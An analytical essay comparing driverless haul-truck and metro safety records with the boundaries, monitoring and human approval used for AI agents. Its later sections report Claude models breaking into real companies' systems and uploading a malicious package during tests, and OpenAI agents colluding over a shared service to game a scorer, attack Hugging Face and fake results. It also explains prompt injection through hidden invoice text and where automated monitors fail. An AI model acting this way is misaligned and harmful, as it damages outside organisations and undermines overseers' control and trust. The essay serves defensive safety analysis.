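Some of these incidents provide little evidence about automation. In January 2018, lightning struck an empty truck on a ramp, and a tyre exploded, damaging the unoccupied cab. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest calling this a serious incident "avoided by automation", but a simple count includes it as one more incident with a driverless truck.

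The database also doesn't record operating hours, so it can't be used to calculate an incident rate. The state's driverless fleet grew from a handful of trucks to several hundred over those years, and the number of incidents would probably have risen even if each truck had become safer. The regulator learns of only a small share of incidents. Jimblebar alone logged 432 driverless truck incidents in five financial years, about eight times the number in the database for the whole state in more than 11 years.

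### Two readings of the Jimblebar study

The Jimblebar log is more useful because it covers one mine as it switched from staffed to driverless trucks. Pascoe and colleagues counted 998 incidents there, 566 with staffed trucks and 432 with driverless ones. Their abstract gives average rates of 968 incidents per million hours for staffed trucks and 866 for driverless trucks, a difference of 11%. But Haight and Burgess-Limerick, summarising the same research, report a fall of more than 90%, from 590 incidents per million hours to 51.

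The two pairs of numbers measure different things. The abstract compares the two kinds of truck over the whole period. The other pair comes from a chart of the yearly rate for all the mine's haul trucks together, and compares the first year with the last:

| Financial year | Incidents per million hours, all haul trucks |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 589.1 |
| 2015 | 857.9 |
| 2016 | 723.6 |
| 2017 | 540.0 |
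| 2018 | 51.0 |

This explains why the numbers differ, but they are still inconsistent. Pascoe and colleagues put the average rate for all trucks over the whole period at 921.4, but the highest yearly rate in the chart is 857.9. The average can't be higher than the highest yearly rate, so either some of the figures are wrong or the chart uses a different measure of hours from the averages.

The rate for 2018 looks especially doubtful. The 2017 rate was only 8% below the 2014 rate, so almost the entire fall happened in 2018. The article also says that the driverless operation's new kinds of incident increased each year. If its total number of incidents also increased each year, at least 87 of the 432 driverless truck incidents must have happened in 2018. At 51 incidents per million hours, that many would take about 1.7 million hours, but the averages imply only about 1.1 million hours for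 all the trucks over all five years. Working 1.7 million hours in one year would take nearly 200 trucks running day and night, at a time when the whole Pilbara had somewhat more than 350 driverless trucks.

Pascoe and colleagues do not publish the hours for each year, so readers cannot resolve the contradiction from the article. The rate may well have fallen in 2018, but the 90% figure is unreliable. In the slide deck *Machine Situational Awareness*, McNinch nevertheless presents the fall from 590 to 51 as a result of years of driverless haulage and credits the finding to a "NIOSH/Queensland study". Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also repeat the 90% in their white paper, as evidence that driverless trucks have a markedly lower collision risk. The chart counts injuries, slides and damaged trays along with collisions, so it would not show a lower collision risk even if its numbers were correct.

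The smaller difference, between 968 and 866, does compare the two kinds of truck, but it is small enough that it could be partly due to chance. If the incidents were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the driverless rate would run from 21% below the staffed rate to 1% above it.

### What counted as an incident

The total rates also hide a large change in what went wrong. The averages imply about 585,000 hours for the staffed trucks and 499,000 for the driverless ones, which gives approximate rates for each kind of incident:

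| Kind of incident | Staffed trucks | Per million hours | Driverless trucks | Per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury to a driver, or to a technician attending to a truck | 136 | 233 | 3 | 6 |
| Contact with another machine | 135 | 231 | 32 | 64 |
| Failure to give way to another haul truck | 74 | 127 | 0 | 0 |
| Slide (staffed) or departure from the lane (driverless) | 20 | 34 | 190 | 381 |
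| Detection of a possible collision with a machine | No such category | – | 135 | 271 |

Injuries fell by far the most. Many of the drivers had hurt their backs, shoulders or necks from sitting for long periods, travelling over rough roads or being jolted when an excavator dropped rock into the tray. An autonomous truck has no driver to injure, so this improvement is real even if the hours are somewhat wrong. The three technicians were injured doing work that people still do around the trucks. One hurt a shoulder lifting a fuel hose, another was testing a truck when its retarder, which slows it, engaged suddenly, and a third put a hand into a spinning lidar that appeared to be still.

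More than three people were probably hurt, though. The water cart driver in the August 2014 collision suffered minor injuries during the study period but was not attending to a truck, so that collision presumably appears in the log under another heading. A log of truck incidents also wouldn't include the strain on controllers who work for hours without a break.

Lane departures and possible collisions make up three-quarters of the driverless incidents. In many of them, the truck braked and nobody was near it. Human drivers probably didn't report similar lapses, so the log may make the driverless trucks look worse than they were. But these incidents should still be counted, because two driverless trucks collided at Jimblebar in 2019 after one slid out of its lane.

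Counting only the incidents that the mine had labeled as health and safety would have made its driverless trucks look much safer. When Pascoe first searched the company's database for that category, some haul truck incidents he had heard about were missing. A significant portion of the incidents involving driverless trucks had been filed under "financial" impacts, presumably because they had damaged a truck without hurting anyone. A truck that leaves its lane can still kill someone the next time, so mines should classify incidents by the harm they could have caused.

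Pascoe worked in the Western Australian industry and had experience running driverless haulage, which helped in interpreting brief reports. The researchers still had to judge what each of the 1,223 incidents involved, and they acknowledge that others might have grouped them differently.

### Rio Tinto's and BHP's comparisons

Rio Tinto gave Haight and Burgess-Limerick its own comparison of haul-truck near misses. Its driverless sites had about 0.27 near misses per million truck hours, and its staffed sites had 2.76, ten times as many. About half of the company's surface mines used driverless trucks, and most of those were in Australia. Haight and Burgess-Limerick warn that the Australian mines may differ from the others in ways unrelated to automation. For example, they might have wider roads, lighter traffic, or workers who are more willing to report a near miss.

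Rio Tinto's definition of a near miss must also be narrow. Jimblebar logged possible collisions with driverless trucks about a thousand times as often as Rio Tinto's driverless sites recorded near misses. The two companies' trucks cannot differ by nearly that much, so Rio Tinto was probably counting only the most serious events. This is reasonable, but it makes the numbers small. At 0.27 near misses per million hours, a fleet of 200 trucks that each worked 6,000 hours a year would have one about every three years. A few unreported cases could therefore change the rate a lot. The January 2018 case in which a light vehicle drove on past a braking truck was discovered only because someone replayed the truck's data.

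BHP said in 2022 that driverless trucks at Jimblebar had led to 75% fewer collision incidents than at its mines without them. This compares one mine with several others, and BHP did not say in that statement whether it had adjusted for the number of trucks or the hours they worked. The comparison would be more convincing if BHP had also published Jimblebar's collision rate before the change, because the mine may already have been safer than the others.

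BHP also reported a 65% fall in events that could have killed someone across its Western Australian iron ore business between the 2018 and 2022 financial years. It credited this partly to technology, particularly driverless haulage at Jimblebar. But Jimblebar had finished replacing its staffed trucks by November 2017, less than halfway through the 2018 financial year, so most of the benefit should already have been in that year's figure. Something else must explain much of the fall, such as the anti-collision programme for other vehicles that BHP mentioned in the same statement.

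Both companies had spent heavily on driverless trucks and had an interest in presenting them as a success, but their figures agree with the injuries in the Jimblebar log. Taking drivers out of hundreds of trucks very likely made mining safer for those drivers. It is harder to tell whether people in bulldozers, graders and light vehicles are safer too. Answering that would require a mine to publish their injuries and near misses separately, with the hours they worked, for several years before and after it introduced driverless trucks.

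### Deaths are too rare to settle the question

None of the Western Australian incidents that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote killed anyone, and the Jimblebar study lists no deaths. According to the trade publication Skillings, Komatsu has commissioned more than 1,000 driverless trucks, which have moved over 11.5 billion metric tons, and reports no "system-related injuries". A manufacturer might not use that term for a water cart driver's injuries if the driver turned in front of a truck and the truck braked as designed.

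Fatal accidents with ordinary haul trucks are also rare. Pascoe and colleagues cite five in Western Australia between 2000 and 2012, or about 0.38 a year. If driverless trucks made up a quarter of the state's fleet for ten years and were exactly as dangerous as the trucks they replaced, they would have, on average, about one fatal accident, and there would be a 38% chance of none. A decade without a death in one state is therefore encouraging but weak evidence.

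Haight and Burgess-Limerick could find detailed incident records only in Australia, although most driverless trucks now work in China. In a country without such records, someone may have died even if no death is known. A longer record from more countries would be stronger evidence.

### Escondida, 2025

Public information about driverless trucks in Chile may depend on who chooses to speak. In August 2025, a union at BHP's Escondida, the world's largest copper mine, said that a driverless truck had collided with a shovel on 25 August and that another had overturned the week before. The union reported no injuries but described "a huge risk to the safety of workers". Its leader, Patricio Tapia, pointed out that people still maintain roads and do other jobs in the area where the trucks drive.

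BHP replied that one of the accidents had happened in March. It said that it was still investigating the collision with the shovel and that nobody had been exposed. It also said that it had trained more than 4,800 workers and "totally eliminated" people's exposure when material is moved in the pit. Reuters' *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* (2025), which reports both accounts, notes that the union has often criticised BHP and has gone on strike during contract talks.

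The company did not deny the accidents. If the truck overturned in March, that was before BHP announced in July that it had finished introducing 33 driverless trucks and eight drills at one of the mine's pits. That timing weakens the union's suggestion that both accidents followed within a month of the announcement, but not its concern about road workers. BHP's claim that it has eliminated exposure is hard to reconcile with Tapia's description unless the company means only the people who used to drive the trucks. The news report does not say whether anyone was in the shovel.

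Two accidents are too few to tell whether Escondida is more dangerous than other mines. At Jimblebar's average rate, 33 trucks each working 6,000 hours a year would have about 170 incidents annually, most of them minor. BHP presumably has an incident log for Escondida like the one for Jimblebar. If it published the log, outsiders could compare the mines.

### Trains and metros

Rio Tinto's driverless trains have had few recorded serious accidents, but no accident rate has been published. In June 2023, Safe to Work counted three derailments since 2019, including one in June 2022. A derailment in February 2024 and a collision in May 2024 bring the total to at least five accidents. Judging whether that is a lot would require knowing how far the trains had travelled and how often staffed ore trains derail over the same distance on similar track.

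On a metro, a single accident can dominate the record. The line in Yokohama had run unattended for 25 years before a train reversed into the buffer. If the line carried 53,000 passengers a day throughout, the 17 injuries amount to one for every 28 million of about 480 million journeys. The day before the accident, the injury rate from trains running in reverse would have been zero, although the faulty design had been in service for years.

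A fair comparison with staffed metros would also have to separate the effect of driverless trains from the effect of station design. Unattended lines usually have platform screen doors and many older staffed lines do not, so the doors alone could explain a lower injury rate on unattended lines.

### Who has to report, and what the public learns

All these counts depend on what the law requires companies to report and what officials publish. Mines in Western Australia notify the regulator of serious incidents, including some that hurt nobody. One mine reported the lightning strike as a "potentially serious occurrence". WorkSafe Western Australia's *Reportable incidents* describes collisions, rollovers and uncontrolled movements that could have killed people, and says mines report such traffic incidents "too frequently". The public usually gets a few sentences about each incident, without the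 mine's name, and the regulator writes longer reports on only a few.

Japan's railways report fewer kinds of event, but the public learns far more about each one. An operator tells the local transport bureau, which informs the transport minister, who notifies the Japan Transport Safety Board. The Board's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) sets out what it must then investigate. On ordinary railways, this includes every collision between trains and almost every derailment and train fire, even if nobody is hurt. It also includes some near misses, such as when a train passes a red signal and gets in another train's way.

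The Board publishes a report on each case, and can publish its progress in the meantime if it expects to need more than a year. The work is slow, and in 2024 the Board had 20 accident investigations open and published seven reports on accidents and three on near misses.

Even these rules could have missed the Yokohama accident, because the train hit a buffer rather than another train and nobody died. Under the definitions in the annual report, an accident like that seems to qualify for investigation only if the Board considers it "particularly exceptional". A regulator therefore needs some freedom to investigate accidents that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee.

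Australia's rail regulator also receives incident reports, but it has published no findings on Rio Tinto's 2024 collision. Requiring companies to report incidents does not by itself help other operators learn from them.

The main AI incident-reporting duties in force in 2026 fall on the companies that develop the most capable models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. As passed, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay. This duty took effect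 in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026.

| | Who reports | Are near misses included? | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines in Western Australia | The mine operator | Yes, if they could have been serious | Short anonymous summaries, and longer reports on a few |
| Railways in Japan | The railway operator | Yes, if they are of certain kinds | A full report on every case the Board investigates |
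| AI in California | The model's developer | Only certain cases of deception by a model | Yearly anonymous summaries, starting in 2027 |
| AI in the European Union | The model's developer | No, the definition requires actual harm | No requirement to publish individual reports |

California's definition covers a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. The only near miss it covers is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If mines had worked under a similar rule, the regulator would not have heard about the two trucks that drove off as workers boarded them, because nobody was hurt.

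The AI laws also make the developer, rather than the company using the system, responsible for reporting incidents. A mine reports an accident whether the truck's software or the mine's own map caused it, even if the manufacturer doesn't know about it. An AI developer may never learn that a customer gave an agent access to the wrong account, and California's law does not require the customer to report it. The law also does not cover agents built on models below its computing threshold.

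California's yearly summaries will have the same weakness as the Western Australian database unless developers also disclose how much their agents are used. Ten incidents in a million tasks would look the same as ten in a billion. A rate per million tasks would be better, though tasks vary more than hours of haul truck operation do. Developers would also first have to agree on what counts as a task.

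## Boundaries for AI agents

Mines use geofences to keep driverless machines within permitted areas. A company deploying an AI agent relies on a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching outside systems, and on permissions, which set what the agent's account can read, change or send. Like geofences, these boundaries can fail because people put them in the wrong place or assume they exist when they don't. Unlike driverless trucks, some agents have spent days looking for ways around their boundaries.

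### Tests that were online by mistake

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic disclosed three of them in July and the fourth in September. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment online.

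The closest mining case is the driverless drill rig that crossed a row of cones because its software boundary did not match them. There, as in Anthropic's tests, people trusted a wrong description of the site. The mine's software did enforce a boundary, though in the wrong place. In Anthropic's tests, the boundary existed only in the prompt, which told the model it was offline without disconnecting it.

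Workers near the drill rig saw the mistake in time to have it stopped. Anthropic found its incidents only afterwards, by searching its records. The first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed the fourth incident, which dated from January. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That seems right, and trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment would probably have exposed the mistake. But some work needs the internet, so isolation is not always possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions in that test too.

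### What the models made of the evidence

A drill rig cannot use cones to detect that its map is wrong. The AI models had plenty of evidence that their surroundings were real, but mostly found reasons to discount it.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package before PyPI removed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Early on, the model wrote in its reasoning that something about PyPI "smells like the REAL internet", but at the next step it concluded that the internet was simulated.

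Anthropic later showed each output from the incident, by itself, to other instances of the same model, which judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real only three times (1% of its actions). The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because Anthropic asked the other instances a direct question, while the original model had no particular reason to comment on every output. But for 72% of its actions, the original model described what it saw as part of the simulation.

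Staff at Jimblebar made a similar mistake when they trusted the map over trucks that had detected unmapped earth banks.

Stronger evidence that the internet was real affected what Mythos 5 wrote more than its actions. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. A flat statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the upload by that route, but in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to do it.

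An internal research model's target machine shut down on schedule after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine, tested whether the internet was real, and decided that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It then broke into neighbouring systems and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. It may have stopped by luck, since it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

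Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, because the company was reachable from the test network and shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and their behaviour was reckless. The open connection and the models' behaviour were separate problems, so fixing one would not fix the other.

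Anyone deploying an agent should not rely on it to notice that it can reach systems outside its boundary. A driverless truck doesn't have to make that judgement, because it may move only within its permission line. An agent could be limited similarly if its network blocked every connection except those on an approved list. None of the four prompts said which systems were in scope, so Anthropic's models had neither a list nor an enforced limit.

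### The break-in at Hugging Face

A written limit may not be enough either. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. Hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had instructed them to target it.

The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

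Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox. The agents were told that only one way of solving each task was allowed and that any other would fail. But the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the permitted way, and many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some noticed that all the sandboxes shared a service for installing software, and they used it to leave messages for one another.

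About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on another company. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scoring worked. They expected the scorer to check their method as well as their answer, and they wanted to get past that check, but OpenAI had never set it up.

METR reports that the agents realised the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the records and warns that these readers made errors, some of which METR may have missed. The size of the attack is probably better established than the agents' reasons for joining it.

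Part of the mining lesson applies here. A diagram of the test would presumably have shown separate sandboxes, but a shared service connected them. Someone who compared the diagram with the actual network could have found that link.

### Why an agent is harder to fence in than a truck

Checking the map would only have been a first step. An autonomous truck can choose only among the roads drawn on its map, and if they are all blocked, it waits. An AI agent with a command line can write a program that nobody planned for, and if that fails, it can write a different one.

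This makes it much harder to show that a boundary is sound. A mine's operators can inspect every road on its map. But an agent that chooses one of 20 commands at each of 100 steps has 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹³⁰, and real agents have far more than 20 commands. Nobody can test them all, so the designers of a sandbox have to block whole classes of action, for example by physically leaving out the network connection.

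The more agents there are, the more likely it is that at least one will find a gap. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. An agent at OpenAI that found something useful could also post it on the message board for hundreds of others, whereas one mine truck crossing its boundary does not make other trucks more likely to cross theirs.

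Agents can also interfere with the evidence. A mine can rely on replays of a truck's data because the truck cannot alter them. METR, however, found at least 96 agent records containing faked results. All the fakes it noticed were small and obvious tests, and it could not rule out that it had missed subtler ones. A record of what an agent did should therefore come from a system the agent cannot write to.

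OpenAI has since described tighter boundaries. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company trains models in environments without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. This resembles the inner geofence at Wilpinjong. It is better than a fence alone because it can still stop the model if the fence fails. However, it can act only once the model is outside, and only if the monitoring recognises the route the model took.

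### Task limits as operating conditions

The geofences at Wilpinjong did not protect the excavator operator, because the excavator and the bulldozers were all working inside them. Similarly, an agent in a sealed sandbox can still delete the wrong file inside it. Finer permissions help, such as letting the agent read a folder but not change it. An agent also needs limits on the kind of work it takes on.

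For driverless trucks, such limits are part of the operating conditions, and trucks that were safe on a dry road slid on a wet one. An agent's operating conditions could include the type of task, its length, the tools available and the version of the model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how unevenly agents perform across the company's own research work, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimates. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but in 25% of tasks writing code for running and serving models.

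Agents also succeeded less often on longer tasks. In October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and people probably avoid giving agents work they expect to go badly, so success rates on randomly chosen tasks could be lower.

Whether an agent is safe to use depends on whether anyone notices its failures, as well as on its success rate. A cut-off at, say, 70% success would allow agents to monitor training runs, where they succeed 79% of the time, but not to write serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If agents attempted 100 tasks of each kind, automatic tests caught 95% of the failed code, and nobody else was watching the training runs, about four coding failures would get through, compared with 21 monitoring failures. These figures overstate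 the danger of both, since some of OpenAI's failures were presumably tasks in which a person stepped in. But an agent with the lower success rate can be safe to use where bad work is easy to spot and discard, and one with the higher rate can be unsafe if nobody else is watching for problems.

Operating conditions are harder to define for an agent than for a truck. Everyone at a mine knows that rain makes roads slippery, even if the controller hears about the rain too late. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) points out that models can match experts on many difficult tasks and still fail at others that most people find simple. A manager therefore cannot judge from a task's apparent difficulty whether an agent will succeed at it. The paper proposes measuring each model's profile of strengths and weaknesses. A company would have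 to repeat these measurements when it changed models, possibly several times a year, whereas a mine keeps its trucks for much longer.

Impossible tasks should have a separate limit, since they preceded some of the worst behaviour. Anthropic built a test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models are clearly better, but no mine would accept a truck that left its road 30% of the times the road was blocked.

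A blocked truck can wait, and giving AI agents a similar option seems to help. In replays of the incident with the internal research model, Anthropic added a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and told the model it would not be penalized for using it with good reason. The model gave up within four turns in every replay that started when it found its target was gone. In replays that started later, after it had begun to question whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time. Agents should therefore have this option from the start, and the people who assign the work should check that it can be done.

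Reminders are less dependable than a geofence. When Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays if the message came immediately before its next action, but in 40% if it had taken three turns since the message. A geofence does not weaken like this, which is a good reason to enforce limits in software wherever possible and use instructions for the rest.

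### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

None of the mining cases involved sabotage, but an AI agent may encounter text written to take control of it, an attack known as prompt injection.

A model receives both its user's request and the documents it reads as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell instructions from information. Suppose an agent processes invoices, and a fraudster sends one containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to change the supplier's bank account number. A person would not see the instruction, but the agent might read and follow it. A truck's lidar can mistake a tumbleweed for an obstacle, but the truck does not take instructions from the objects it detects.

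A sandbox offers limited protection here, because the agent may do the damage with permissions it legitimately holds. An attacker also makes rare failures more likely. In the Joo Koon collision, several protections failed in sequence by chance, but an attacker who finds a similar sequence in an agent's defences can trigger it repeatedly, against every company that uses the same agent. A long record without accidents is therefore even weaker evidence of safety for an agent that reads strangers' messages than for a truck.

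The Hugging Face break-in shows how easily text in an agent's surroundings can redirect its work, even without an outside attacker. Agents that found the message board received requests and assignments from other agents, and METR thinks they may have taken these for instructions. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some situations, so these agents may have been more receptive to such messages than others would be.

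The safest approach is to assume that some hidden instructions will get through and to limit what they can achieve. An agent that reads messages from outside should not also be able to see confidential data and send it elsewhere. For invoices, an agent could extract only the invoice number, date and amount. Ordinary software could then compare these with the purchase order and take the bank details from the company's own records. An invoice could still contain a false amount, but a hidden instruction could not change which account gets paid. The drawback is that staff would have to handle genuine changes of bank details. Having a person approve each payment can add protection if that person actually checks it.

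### Opening a new system to an agent

At Jimblebar, the mine released a new loop to its trucks without marking it or telling drivers what it was for. A safer release would have had five steps: mapping the road, marking it, announcing it, testing it and opening it. The same steps work for giving an agent access to a new system. Suppose a company wants its invoice agents to be able to prepare payments in the accounts system, but not to send them or change bank details.

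| Step | New haul road | Access to the accounts system |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Survey the ground and draw the road and its intersections | Log in as each agent and list everything that the account can read, change or send |
| Mark | Put up signs where drivers will see them | Name the permitted systems and actions in the task, and label the agents' entries so that staff recognise them |
| Announce | Tell drivers what the road is for and when trucks will use it | Tell the accounts staff, the system's owner and any outside contractor what the agents will do |
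| Test | Drive the road and compare it with the map | Try each forbidden action from the agents' accounts, then give the agents difficult tasks using dummy data |
| Open | Release the road to the trucks | Allow reading first and draft payments later, with a date on which access ends |

The map has to show what the accounts can do, which may differ from what somebody requested. For instance, a new account may belong to a group of finance users who can also open the payroll. The map should also include shared services, because one connected the sandboxes at OpenAI.

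When several companies work together, it is easy to skip announcing the change. Anthropic said an outside partner, Irregular, ran its test environment, and TechSpot links the open internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and another party, presumably Irregular. The companies that built the Yokohama train also held different beliefs about who was responsible for what. Before the invoice agents start, one named person should be responsible for checking that the agents cannot use the payment button.

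The testing step covers two things, and permissions are much easier to test than the other. Someone logs in as an agent and tries to open the payroll. One attempt is usually enough to show whether the system blocks that particular route.

Testing an agent's behaviour takes many more attempts than testing its permissions, because the agent may act differently each time. The company could give it an invoice with no matching purchase order, to see whether it reports the problem or invents an order. It could also try an invoice with a hidden instruction. If the agent misbehaved in 5% of such cases, there would be a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong in 20 tests (0.95²⁰). The company would need 59 tests with no misbehaviour to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 5%, and that would apply only to invoices like the ones it had tried. It makes sense to rely on permissions for anything that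 would be expensive to get wrong, such as sending money, and on the agent's behaviour for things staff can easily correct.

Before opening access, the company should write down what it tested and what happened. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly argues that developers should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. A page would probably be enough for the invoice agents.

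Permissions change as staff join, leave and reorganise, much as a pit changes with digging, so the company has to repeat the tests. Repeating them is difficult at a mine because someone has to drive out and look. A company can write a short program that logs in as an agent every night, tries to open the payroll and use the payment button, and suspends the agent's account if either attempt succeeds.

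## Supervising AI agents and sharing systems with them

Companies can use permissions to block some of an AI agent's actions. For the rest, they usually rely on a person to approve the action, stop the agent when it goes wrong, or take over. Most of the evidence on how well this supervision works concerns coding agents, because programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale.

### Requests that people approve without reading

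Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests, which could be reasonable because most requests are harmless. To test whether people would notice a harmful one, the company had a research vendor run a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

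The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But they also got worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of this decline could be because people who click quickly reach their 50th request sooner. The decline still resembles the effect of the constant fault messages at Northparkes.

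In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Developers who knew about security incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review, perhaps because the heaviest users hear about more incidents and face more requests. The sample was not representative, and the developers reported their own habits.

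People can also supervise an agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) divides Claude Code sessions into turns, each lasting from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. New users switched off approvals completely in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

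Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users stop approving each action and start monitoring the agent instead. The Decoder, a technology news site, is more sceptical and points out that these users do not intervene much more often. The reasons for interrupting support the sceptical view. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). None of the common reasons was specifically to prevent harm, although some of the corrections may have done so. The interruption rate is therefore a better measure of whether people keep agents on task than of whether they would stop a dangerous command in time.

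People seem to pay more attention to plans. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of these rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but they show that people are reading the plans. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjusting how much freedom coding agents have, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred the agent to check in at important milestones. Another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that developers start supervising while they are configuring the agent and planning the work. A company would probably get more from its staff by asking them to approve a plan and a few serious actions rather than everything.

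### Software that reviews the actions

Instead of constantly requesting approval, Anthropic's auto mode uses a second AI model to review the agent's actions. The company says auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Therefore 110 commands (10%) would have got past both, and adding a human check would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

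Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of auto mode. The agent can read files and edit its own project without review. For riskier actions, a fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision, and the model reasons at length only about the actions the filter flags. In tests, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. They missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

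Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 10,000 actions, a reviewer with these error rates would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. A person who checked only those 48 would have far fewer decisions to make, and about one in six would involve a dangerous action. Auto mode usually leaves the person out of even these decisions. It returns the refusal to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the task. The user hears about it only if the agent asks, or after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

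Anthropic sells the product it tested, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation of its results. He accepts that automatic review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He would rather find ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. After its collision, the Wilpinjong mine reached a similar arrangement, with an automatic stop as the main protection and people as a backup.

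### How many agents can one person run?

The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. If the user needs 30 seconds to read the result and reply, the fan-out formula gives 45 ÷ 30 + 1 = 2.5, so one person could keep two agents busy.

One person can supervise more agents when tasks take longer. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model took about 40 minutes per task in simulations based on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. If checking each result took ten minutes, one person could run 40 ÷ 10 + 1 = 5 agents. The ratio of task time to checking time is the same as in the earlier queueing example, so the person would be busy 80% of the time and a finished agent would wait about 12 minutes on average. With four agents, the person would be busy just under 70% of the time, the level above which people do noticeably worse.

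Some people leave agents alone for much longer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a customer who left an agent running from 10 pm to 5 am and found three proposed code changes in the morning. If reviewing them took an hour, the formula would give a maximum of eight such agents, but it would not show whether any of them had caused damage overnight.

Claude Code asks for help, unlike the bulldozer that hit the excavator at Wilpinjong. It stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stops itself more often than users interrupt it. But an agent asks only when something seems unclear, so one that has confidently mistaken a live database for a test copy has no reason to ask.

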